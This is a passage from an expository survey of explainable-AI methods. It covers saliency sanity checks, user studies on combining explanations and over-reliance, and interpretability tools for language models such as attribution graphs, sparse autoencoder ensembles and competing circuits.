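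Many explanation methods are closely related. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof about networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. If such a network has no bias terms (added constants) and the baseline is zero, a common form of LRP and one version of the DeepLIFT method give exactly the same result as gradient times input. Integrated Gradients does too, because the gradient of such a network is constant along the line from zero to the input. Agreement among these four methods would then provide no more evidence than one of them alone.

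Real networks usually have bias terms, so the match is not exact, but the methods still tend to resemble one another. Five of the ten explainers that Xu and colleagues merged belong to this family: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two SHAP variants built on those methods. In a vote, such a family can outweigh a method that works differently. Barr and colleagues make the same point about bottleneck distance, which favors explanations close to the others, so if most of the candidates are poor, the winner will probably be poor too.

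Explainers can also agree because they respond to the image and barely to the network. Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests for this:

- *Model randomisation*: replace the network's learned weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and compare the new heat map with the original.
- *Data randomisation*: train the same kind of network on randomly shuffled labels, and compare its heat maps with those of the properly trained network.

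A heat map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal when the network's weights are randomized. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation failed because its heat maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image without using a network.

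Guided Grad-CAM, the product of the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM heat maps, also failed, although Grad-CAM had passed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the criticism of guided backpropagation applies to the product too. Grad-CAM's coarse map multiplies neighbouring pixels by almost the same number, so it barely changes the fine detail. Merging a sound method with an unsound one can therefore produce an unsound result. Averaging reduces the unsound method's effect but doesn't remove it. In Rieger and Hansen's main experiment, for example, guided backpropagation had only a fifth of the weight.

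Results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the heat maps. With random weights, the outline of a bird was still visible in both methods' maps. The maps stayed similar when the researchers ignored the signs, but the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately when they included them. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird's shape appears whatever the network does, and heat maps from unrelated networks can look alike to a person.

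*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that a method can fail these tests and still score well elsewhere. In Rieger and Hansen's experiment, guided backpropagation was the best single method on ResNet50 and beat an edge detector on all five networks. It may score well because edges often belong to the main object, and covering that object usually changes the prediction.

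Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the randomisation tests were unfair to guided backpropagation. In a picture of a single centred object, the correct heat map highlights the object, and so might the heat map of an untrained network. The two maps would then match even if the explainer worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld therefore made images with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to identify only the object from a certain group. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

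This shows that guided backpropagation does respond to the network in some cases. On ordinary photographs, however, its heat maps would look the same for an untrained network, so they can't show what the trained one has learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the model randomisation test may be too easy to pass for it to distinguish good methods from bad ones. Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, includes it as a complementary check and acknowledges its shortcomings.

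The same idea could help to interpret agreement. If two explainers agree about a trained network, a researcher could run both on a copy with random weights. If they agree just as well there, the match probably comes from the image or the similarity of the two methods. If they agree much more on the trained network, the agreement at least reflects something the network has learned, although both explainers could still misdescribe it in the same way.

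## Does seeing several explanations improve people's trust or decisions?

People tend to like having several explanations, but experiments provide little evidence that several are better than one at helping people predict what a model will do or decide when to follow it. The results look more promising when the extra explanation gives reasons against the model's prediction, because people then follow fewer of the model's mistakes.

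Some experiments test simulatability, some test reliance, and others only ask people how much they trust the system. A good result on one measure is weak evidence about the other two.

### Four explainers against each one alone

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a combination of four explainers with each of the four alone. Two were LIME and Anchors. The third, a prototype method, shows a similar case that the model has learned to use as a reference. The fourth, a decision-boundary method, edits the input step by step until the prediction changes.

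The participants were 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests across ten groups (five kinds of explanation for each of two datasets). One dataset contained excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative. The other contained personal details, which a network used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

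Hase and Bansal measured simulatability in two ways. In *forward simulation*, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In *counterfactual simulation*, participants saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted its output after some words or values in the input changed. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so guessing the true answer did not help.

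The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to participants' accuracy. The first two columns and the last two divide the same answers in different ways.

| Explanation | Tabular data | Text | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.3 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchors | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 1.7 | 3.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
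| Decision boundary | 5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| All four | 0.3 | 3.8 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

On the tabular data, the composite explanation raised accuracy by only 0.33 points (p = .95), while LIME alone raised it by 11.25 (p = .014). The composite included LIME's explanation, so anyone who ignored the other three parts should have done about as well as the LIME group. Perhaps the extra material distracted people.

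Chance could also explain the gap. The 95% interval runs from about −10 to 11 points for the composite and from about 2 to 20 for LIME. If we treat the two groups as independent, the difference is 10.9 points, give or take 13.6, so the experiment doesn't establish that LIME alone works better than the composite. LIME's own result should also be read with some caution, because only two of the 20 changes in the table were significant at the 5% level (the other was the prototype method in counterfactual simulation), and we would expect about one even if no explanation had any effect.

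The composite had the largest gain on text and the second largest in counterfactual simulation, but neither gain was significant. The groups were so small that the intervals include gains of 10 points or more on both kinds of data. The experiment therefore neither shows nor rules out a benefit from combining explainers.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. The composite scored 4.5 on text and 5.1 on tabular data, second to LIME on both. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants who gave higher ratings predicted the model's output more accurately. On the tabular data, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and 5.3 points. A company that chose explanations by asking users which they preferred might well pick the composite without any evidence that it helped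 them understand the model.

### Dashboards and reliance on wrong advice

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured people's reliance on AI advice by asking 306 participants to judge ten loan applications with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's advice and could change their decision.

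One group saw the advice without any explanation. The other four groups had the same five explainers: SHAP, a counterfactual method, a decision tree, a plot of one feature's overall effect, and a tool for trying out changes to the application. One of these groups used a dashboard with a tab for each explainer. The other three each used a different chatbot. The first chatbot followed a menu, the second followed a menu and also commented on the user's own reasons, and the third ran on GPT-4.

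| | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Menu chatbot with comments | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Accepted right advice after a wrong first decision | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right first decision despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
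| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

All four groups with explanations followed the model's advice more often than the group without, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. When the advice was wrong, they were also much less likely to stick to a correct decision, a problem called over-reliance. Only the menu chatbot significantly increased how often people accepted correct advice.

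Compared with people who saw no explanation, dashboard users were 15 percentage points more likely to accept correct advice after a wrong first decision, but 28 points more likely to give up a correct decision for wrong advice. The effect of a persuasive explanation on accuracy therefore depends heavily on how good the model is. As a rough guide, the dashboard improves accuracy only if the AI is right in more than 65% of the cases where the person initially disagrees with it (0.65 × 15 ≈ 0.35 × 28).

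This is why higher trust isn't a success in itself. Someone who followed all of the advice in this experiment would have scored 70%, higher than any group's average. An explanation that led everyone to follow the AI's advice would therefore have raised both trust and accuracy without helping anyone spot a mistake. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would have lowered everyone's accuracy to 40%.

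He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an "illusion of explanatory depth", a belief that they understood the system better than they did. People who felt they understood the AI better tended to over-rely on it more. The GPT-4 group also did worst at naming the three most important features, as ranked by SHAP, although they rated the explanations about as highly as the other groups did. Fluent answers may have made the explanations more convincing without making them clearer.

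Reported trust changed less than behaviour. People who used the dashboard or either menu chatbot found the AI more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. But He and colleagues found no significant effect on how reliable people thought the AI was or on their general trust in it. Researchers using only a trust questionnaire could have missed most of the over-reliance.

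The experiment can't show whether having several explainers caused any of this, because no group had just one. SHAP alone might have been equally persuasive. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023) reports similar over-reliance among 245 people, the same number as in the first four groups of the later paper. The two papers appear to describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

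### What clinicians and other experts say they want

Experts often ask for more than one type of explanation. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, eight cardiovascular health professionals wanted SHAP, counterfactuals and Anchors together, or at least SHAP with counterfactuals. Most thought SHAP gave a good quick overview and was often sufficient. One clinician proposed showing SHAP by default and letting users click through to counterfactuals when they needed more detail. These design ideas are sensible, but we can't tell from stated preferences which design leads to better care.

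A survey of 12 cardiologists in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* has the same limitation. The cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from SHAP results for heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the model's prediction, and nine would have been comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. Nobody saw the SHAP results without the text, so we can't tell from the survey what the text added. The survey also measured only perceived trust, and language models sometimes reverse the direction of a feature's effect when they write such reports.

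*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three conditions, in which participants saw an AI's result alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and a clinical explanation. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the AI's advice. Each condition had six cases, and the researchers varied the order of the conditions between participants.

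Clinicians accepted the advice more readily when a clinical explanation accompanied the SHAP chart than in either of the other conditions. Those who reported more trust and satisfaction also tended to accept more of the advice. Acceptance is a behaviour, so it is stronger evidence than survey answers, but it is an improvement only when the advice is right. No condition gave the clinical explanation without SHAP, so the combination may have helped, or clinicians may have responded only to the explanation in familiar terms and ignored the chart.

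The three experts who tried the XALIGN interface, which shows heat maps from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME and uses squares for the forest's rules, were also positive. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues interviewed two visualisation specialists and one specialist in meteorological data while they used it. The underlying model classified events by whether a weather model and real observations both indicated ice in clouds or conflicted. All three agreed that the interface would help them avoid trusting a model too much. But only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure.

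The meteorological specialist, who had less experience with explainers, understandably found it hard to relate the rules to the attributions. An event's minimum height appeared in many of the forest's rules but had attributions close to zero, because a rule can appear deep in a decision tree and affect very few cases. Someone who takes a large square to mean a large effect will misread the combined display, so users also have to learn how to read the two explanations together.

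Kathirgamanathan and colleagues describe these sessions as initial feedback. They did not compare XALIGN with a single explainer or measure whether the experts caught wrong predictions. The sessions also provided little evidence about how people handle conflicting explanations, because the three attribution methods mostly agreed on the meteorological data. The methods contradicted each other more clearly on the German Credit data, which the researchers used only to introduce the interface.

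Trust can also rise when some of the predictions are wrong. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge eight news items with help from a simulated AI that was plainly wrong about two of them. Crowdworkers reported more trust when they saw either highlighted passages or a written explanation than when they saw the AI's rating alone. They also followed the wrong ratings more than the journalists did, but this is weak evidence that the explanations were to blame, because it compares two kinds of people rather than ratings with and without explanations.

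DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes similar concerns about a *Nature Medicine* study whose participants included primary care physicians and lay people. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendations may have done more harm than good in some situations.

### An explanation from a model that disagrees

A second explanation could make people more careful if it supported a different conclusion. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested this in *Dissenting Explanations*, using predictions from two models. If one model predicts that a hotel review is real and another predicts that it is fake, the explanation of the second prediction is a *dissenting explanation* for the first.

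Their 178 participants each judged whether the same 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. The reviews came from a collection of 1,600, half genuine TripAdvisor reviews and half written by people who had seen only the hotel's name and website. The researchers chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed.

The main model was wrong about 8 of the 20. All participants saw its prediction, and the researchers divided them into four groups:

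- The first group saw no explanation.
- The second saw highlighted words that supported the prediction.
- The third saw the same highlights, then the other model's opposite prediction with its own highlights.
- The fourth saw words for and against the prediction, all from the main model's explanation.

LIME chose the highlighted words in every case. Over-reliance, measured as the share of the eight wrong predictions that participants followed, was significantly lower in the group that saw a dissenting explanation than in the group that saw only supporting words (p < .001). The dissent group also reported the lowest trust, which is reasonable given that the model was wrong 40% of the time.

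Participants in the fourth group also saw evidence on both sides, but they over-relied significantly more than the dissent group did (p = .009), so seeing such evidence was not enough to produce the effect. The dissent group learned that another model disagreed and also saw its reasons. Learning of the disagreement alone might have made people equally cautious, but no group saw the opposite prediction without an explanation.

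Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and Reingold and colleagues regard this as good news. But it also means that people probably rejected more right predictions. Let $r$ be the share of the 12 right predictions that people follow and $w$ the share of the 8 wrong ones. Their accuracy is then

$$\frac{12r + 8(1-w)}{20}.$$

If $w$ falls by 15 percentage points and accuracy stays the same, $r$ must fall by 10 points. Dissent seems to have made people more sceptical of predictions in general, but not much better at telling right ones from wrong ones. This can still be useful when following a wrong prediction does more harm than ignoring a right one.

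Dissent would be more useful if it occurred mostly when the main model was wrong. Reingold and colleagues also looked for ways to increase it, for example by rewarding a second model during training for disagreeing with the main model. With the strongest reward they report, disagreement rose from 8.7% to 16.6% of the test reviews, but the share of the main model's errors that the second model corrected fell slightly, from 40% to 36%.

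The main model was wrong about 38 of the 320 test reviews. The second model therefore went from being right in about 15 of 28 disagreements to about 14 of 53, which means it was wrong in nearly all of the additional disagreements.

The researchers can also make a second model disagree with the first about a chosen review by adding that review to the second model's training data with the opposite label. When the second model had only 320 training examples, this worked 91% of the time, and the model was still 84% accurate on other reviews. But if a developer can produce an opposing explanation for almost any prediction, the opposing explanation isn't evidence that the prediction is wrong and can only prompt people to think again.

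### Arguments for and against one answer

Language models can generate arguments for and against an answer without a second prediction. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge answers to difficult exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

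One group saw only the answers. A second also saw an argument that the answer was right, and a third saw arguments both for and against it. A fourth saw R1's *reasoning trace*, the text it generated before answering, and a fifth saw a summary of that trace. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The rejection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, given that half of the answers were wrong.

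| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% | 47% |
| Argument for | 75% | 42% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% | 41% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 45% | 60% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 56% | 44% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Adding the opposing argument helped them reject more wrong answers, but also led them to reject some right ones. The group shown the reasoning trace was as accurate as the group shown both arguments, so Palod and colleagues go too far in concluding that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The two groups made different mistakes, and the two-sided version is preferable if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting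 a right one.

The differences in accuracy are also smaller than the margin of error. Each group made about 200 judgments, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, even if we treat every judgment as independent. Accuracy with the two-sided version was 2 points higher than with the one-sided version and less than 7 points higher than with the answer alone.

Two arguments also give people more to read than one, so a group that saw two arguments *for* the answer would have helped separate the effect of seeing opposing arguments from the effect of length. The benefit may also depend on the reader. The two-sided version helped most when people doubted they could solve the problem, while traces and summaries seemed more helpful to people who found the problem familiar.

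Neither of these experiments tests the kind of conflict that SHAP and LIME produce. A dissenting explanation supports a different prediction, and an argument against an answer is a reason to reject it. When SHAP attributes a loan refusal to income and LIME attributes it to debt, both explain the refusal, and neither gives the loan officer a reason to think it was wrong. The studies that Bove and colleagues describe, in which conflicting explanations confused people and lowered their trust, are closer to this case. But lower trust improves decisions only if the explainers conflict more often when the model is wrong.

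In the malaria study, the classifier was right more often when more explanation methods supported its result. Showing technicians how many methods supported each result might help them decide which blood smears to check again. A worthwhile test would compare this display with the model's own confidence score, which takes less time to compute and might provide the same information.

### Overload, overlap and order

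In the loan experiment, the dashboard group took 12 minutes longer on average than the group without explanations, and the GPT-4 group took 40 minutes longer, with no significant gain in accuracy. The experiment also found no significant difference in understanding, trust or reliance between the dashboard and the menu chatbots, although Aishwarya argues that dashboards overload people and that a chatbot could avoid this by giving only the explanation a user asks for.

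This doesn't show that overload is harmless, because the dashboard displayed one explainer at a time, so no group had to take in all five at once. The composite explanation in Hase and Bansal's experiment comes closer to testing for overload. Overload could explain its poor result on tabular data, but Hase and Bansal did not measure mental effort, so we can't tell whether the result was due to overload or chance.

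The amount of overlap between explanations matters as well as their number. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose choosing a second explanation to correct the mistake that people are most likely to make when they read the first. It should add something new, but the two should share enough for readers to connect them. If $H(Y)$ is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount it shares with the first, the gain from adding it is

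$$IG(Y,X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y).$$

The loan applicant with an income rating of 1 and a savings rating of 3 shows how this could work. SHAP gave each rating half a point, so the applicant might think that saving more would help. The counterfactual "with an income rating of 2, this applicant would have got the loan" corrects that mistake, but it could suggest that savings played no part. SHAP's half point for savings corrects that second mistake. The rule "if the income rating is below 2, refuse" adds little to the counterfactual, because both give the same threshold for income.

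The formula is more of a guide than a measurement. Xuan and colleagues suggest estimating $H$ from, for example, an explanation's length or number of features, which are poor measures of what a reader learns. They had also not yet tested their pairs on users. One comparison they planned is with a simple warning about what the first explanation leaves out. That would be a good test because a one-sentence warning is much quicker to read than a second explanation.

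Different types of explanation seem to have different strengths. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested four types separately with 288 people who judged loan applications. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than other types, but counterfactuals improved their overall accuracy, while feature-based explanations did not. These results suggest that designers shouldn't simply pick the types that users find clearest. Cau and Spano suggest combining types so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses, but they did not test a combination.

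The order of explanations could also matter, because people may interpret later information based on what they saw first. Xuan and colleagues mention this risk, but the experiments here were not designed to measure it. In the hotel-review experiment, the main model's prediction always came before the dissenting one. If people give more weight to what they see first, the dissenting prediction might have had a larger effect had it come first. In the loan experiment, dashboard users chose their own order, so any link between order and decisions could reflect differences between the users who chose each order rather than an effect of the order itself.

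A simple test of order would give two groups the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Testing the clinician's suggestion of SHAP first, with counterfactuals on request, would need a third group that saw both at once. Without that group, a good result might come from the order or from most people reading only one explanation.

### Separating the combination from the extra information

To find out what a combination of two explainers adds, researchers need at least four groups: one with no explanation, one with each explainer alone, and one with both. Suppose people predict a model's output correctly 60% of the time with no explanation, 70% with SHAP, 66% with a counterfactual and 72% with both. The combination beats SHAP by 2 points. But the counterfactual added 6 points when people had nothing else, so most of its benefit disappears once they have SHAP:

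$$(72 - 70) - (66 - 60) = -4 .$$

Comparing both explanations with none would show a gain of 12 points without revealing that SHAP alone provides 10 of them. The loan experiment has this problem because it had no group with a single explainer. Hase and Bansal did test each explainer alone, so their design can show whether the composite beats its parts, but not why, because the composite was also longer.

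Separating these effects requires a fifth group that sees an equal amount of extra material from a single explainer, such as SHAP values for several similar applicants. The hotel-review experiment came closest, because its fourth group saw extra evidence from the main model rather than from a second model.

Testing every combination of explanations quickly requires many participants. Schmitt and colleagues never showed highlights and written explanations together, explaining that testing every combination would have taken too many resources. Five explainers, as in the loan experiment, can be shown in 32 combinations, including none. With about 60 people in each group, that would take more than 1,900 participants. A test of one well-chosen pair would need about 300, roughly as many as He and colleagues recruited.

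## How are interpretability methods combined on large language models?

Most of the explainers covered so far relate a model's output to its inputs. Researchers who study language models also want to know what happens in between, and there too they can run methods in sequence or in parallel.

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token, at every layer, by a long list of numbers called activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Four tools come up repeatedly:

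- A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns *features*, although they are not inputs like income or savings. Many of them match a recognisable concept.
- An *automated label* is a short description of a feature, written by another language model that has read passages in which the feature is active.
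- An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how strongly tokens and features influence one another, and the output, on one prompt.
- An *intervention* changes a feature's activation while the model runs, to see what happens to the output.

### From features to an intervention

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a chain of this kind and applied it to an 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the 18-layer model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

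The team extracted features with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It predicts the output of the model's MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time), so it can replace them. This produces a surrogate model that runs on features instead of neurons. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. On a test set that left out the easiest prompts, the surrogate's most likely next token matched the original model's half the time.

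Half is not enough to explain a particular output, so for each prompt the team added the transcoder's errors back in as fixed terms. The surrogate's output then matches the original model's exactly on that prompt. Matching outputs don't show that the two models work in the same way, as with the earlier surrogate that relied on $x_2$ instead of $x_1$. The error terms also leave gaps in the explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a garbled request to write malware, almost everything in the graph at the garbled words was error, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

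The dictionary can also divide concepts too finely. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

Labelling comes next. The team sometimes started from automated labels but found human ones more reliable, so people did most of this work. In a study of addition, they mistakenly took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They could catch the mistake because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can list every input that might activate a feature related to refusals.

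The attribution graph then links the features. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the surrogate connects it to feature $t$ with weight $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The edges into a feature sum to its total input, much as complete attributions sum to a prediction. In the acronym example, three paths led from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote "DAG", passing through features that promote the right letter in the right position. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team pruned the graphs and grouped similar features by hand. Pruning typically reduced the number of nodes by 90% and the behaviour explained by 20%.

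The graph doesn't show how the model selects which earlier tokens to use, because the method takes these *attention patterns* as given. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. In the graph, this answer traces back to a feature active on tokens following "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Finally, the team tested the graph by reversing the sign of a group of features' activations, running the original model from that point, and checking whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. Suppressing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected.

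The addition example is a better test because the prediction is more specific. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, so the two paths are at least partly separate.

As with the earlier chains, running the original model is a stronger check than adding another description, because a better label or a fluent summary of the graph would repeat any errors in the features. The answer 98 suggests that Haiku added 9 to itself once the 6 was gone. If so, suppressing the 9 should have made Haiku add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. These results are consistent with the separate paths but not with this explanation of the last digit.

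Interventions also have limits. They may not reveal a wrong label, since suppressing a feature for "6 plus 9" or one for "the sum ends in 5" would make a final 5 less likely here. Testing 37 + 58 could distinguish them, because only the second feature should be active there. The team also changed several features at once, kept the attention patterns fixed, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Reversing an activation gives the feature a value it never takes by itself, so the test has the same problem as masking with unrealistic inputs.

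More systematic tests gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But when the team made the same change in the surrogate and the original model, the results diverged increasingly in later layers.

Later work supports treating intervention as the harder test. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), several AI agents found features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of these features reliably steered the model's output.

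An intervention also needs a control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied circuits, small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a task. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit, at least when the circuits consisted of large components. Many of these components served most tasks. A drop in accuracy after an intervention is therefore weak evidence unless a comparable intervention elsewhere reduces accuracy less.

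### Training several sparse autoencoders

A single sparse autoencoder finds only some of the features in a model's activations, and another trained from a different random start finds a partly different set. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) combined eight sparse autoencoders, both in parallel and in sequence.

In the parallel version, *naive bagging*, each autoencoder learns to reconstruct the same activations $a$ from a different random start, and the final reconstruction is their average. In *boosting*, each autoencoder learns to reconstruct whatever the previous ones missed, and the final reconstruction is their sum:

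$$\hat a_{\text{bag}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j(a), \qquad \hat a_{\text{boost}} = g_1(a) + g_2\big(a - g_1(a)\big) + \dots$$

Suppose an activation is 10 and every autoencoder recovers 90% of what it receives. Bagging averages their outputs, which gives 9 however many there are. Boosting trains a second autoencoder on the remaining 1, which recovers 0.9 and brings the total to 9.9. Boosting therefore reduces errors that all the autoencoders share, while bagging reduces only random ones.

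The combined reconstruction uses the features of all eight dictionaries, whereas averaging attributions replaces several explanations with one. Gadgil and colleagues therefore compared each ensemble with a single large autoencoder that had the same number of features. In the table, explained variance measures how well each method reconstructs the activations, and stability measures how closely the features from one training run match those from another. Both have a maximum of 1.

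| Language model | Measure | One large autoencoder | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Explained variance | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| | Stability | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Pythia-160M | Explained variance | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| | Stability | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Explained variance | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| | Stability | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

Boosting gave the best reconstruction on all three models, and bagging gave the most stable features. Some of that stability may come from repetition. If eight autoencoders all learn the same common features, the ensemble contains many near-copies that are easy to match in another run. On GELU-1L, bagging scored 0.31 on the paper's measure of diversity, compared with 0.96 for the large autoencoder.

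Reconstruction has an advantage over the faithfulness tests for attributions because it can be checked against the model's true activations. But a good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are useful, so Gadgil and colleagues also tested the ensembles on practical tasks.

In one task, they trained a classifier to identify people's professions from their biographies, using data in which profession and gender went together, such as male professors and female nurses. They then deleted the 20 features most closely related to gender. A score of 0 means the deletion didn't help, and 1 means the classifier became as accurate as one trained on balanced data. For professors and nurses, the large autoencoder scored 0.047, bagging 0.021 and boosting 0.066.

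Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging did badly because deleting 20 features left near-copies of them. Boosting scored highest for all four pairs of professions, but even its best score closed less than 7% of the gap. On another task, detecting a concept such as a news topic from a single feature, no approach was consistently best, and most of the differences were within the margin of error.

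In boosting, which trains the autoencoders in sequence, the first autoencoder tends to learn broad features and the last one specific ones. On Pythia-160M, a feature from the first covered programming terms in general, while one from the last covered terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". Someone who wants one feature per concept may therefore prefer bagging, and someone who can combine several features may prefer boosting.

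### Incompatible circuits that pass the same tests

Researchers who use ensembles assume that different runs find different parts of one explanation, but with circuits, the runs may find different explanations. In 2025, Méloux and others listed every candidate explanation for some toy networks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), they found that several different circuits met the field's criteria at the same time, as did several interpretations of those circuits.

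Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same thing in GPT-2, a real but small language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched for another and penalized reuse of the first circuit's connections.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, of which they shared 96. Each circuit got every test sentence right with all other connections switched off. The overlap is very small, and Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance, but it is roughly double the 46 or so connections that two random circuits of these sizes would share.

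This shows that each circuit can do the task alone, but not that either can take over from the other within the full model. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal or the rest of the network interferes.

Interventions don't always show which algorithm a network carries out. To test for a particular algorithm, researchers sometimes match its variables to the network's activations, then check that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the activations matched to it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under reasonable assumptions, a flexible enough matching can map any network to any algorithm. So the test is informative only if the researcher restricts the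 matching in advance, usually to linear functions.

Different circuits may describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, changing only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that structural differences alone don't show that the mechanisms differ. They suggest testing each circuit on the others' inputs and keeping only the connections that recur in most runs.

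*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether that reply holds when the analyst's settings vary instead of the prompts. It ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 and the same sentence-completion task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the circuit's size and location in the network.

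Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in the late layers. The typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Their functional agreement was also close to chance (0.015, where 0 is chance), so they don't appear to be two descriptions of the same mechanism.

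Differences in circuit size account for part of the 73%. When size was held constant and left out of the statement, the location still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. Mahale therefore accepts that the circuits contain real information about the model but considers them too unstable to file. More than half of the circuits came from one of the four metrics, because the other three often yielded no circuit that met the threshold.

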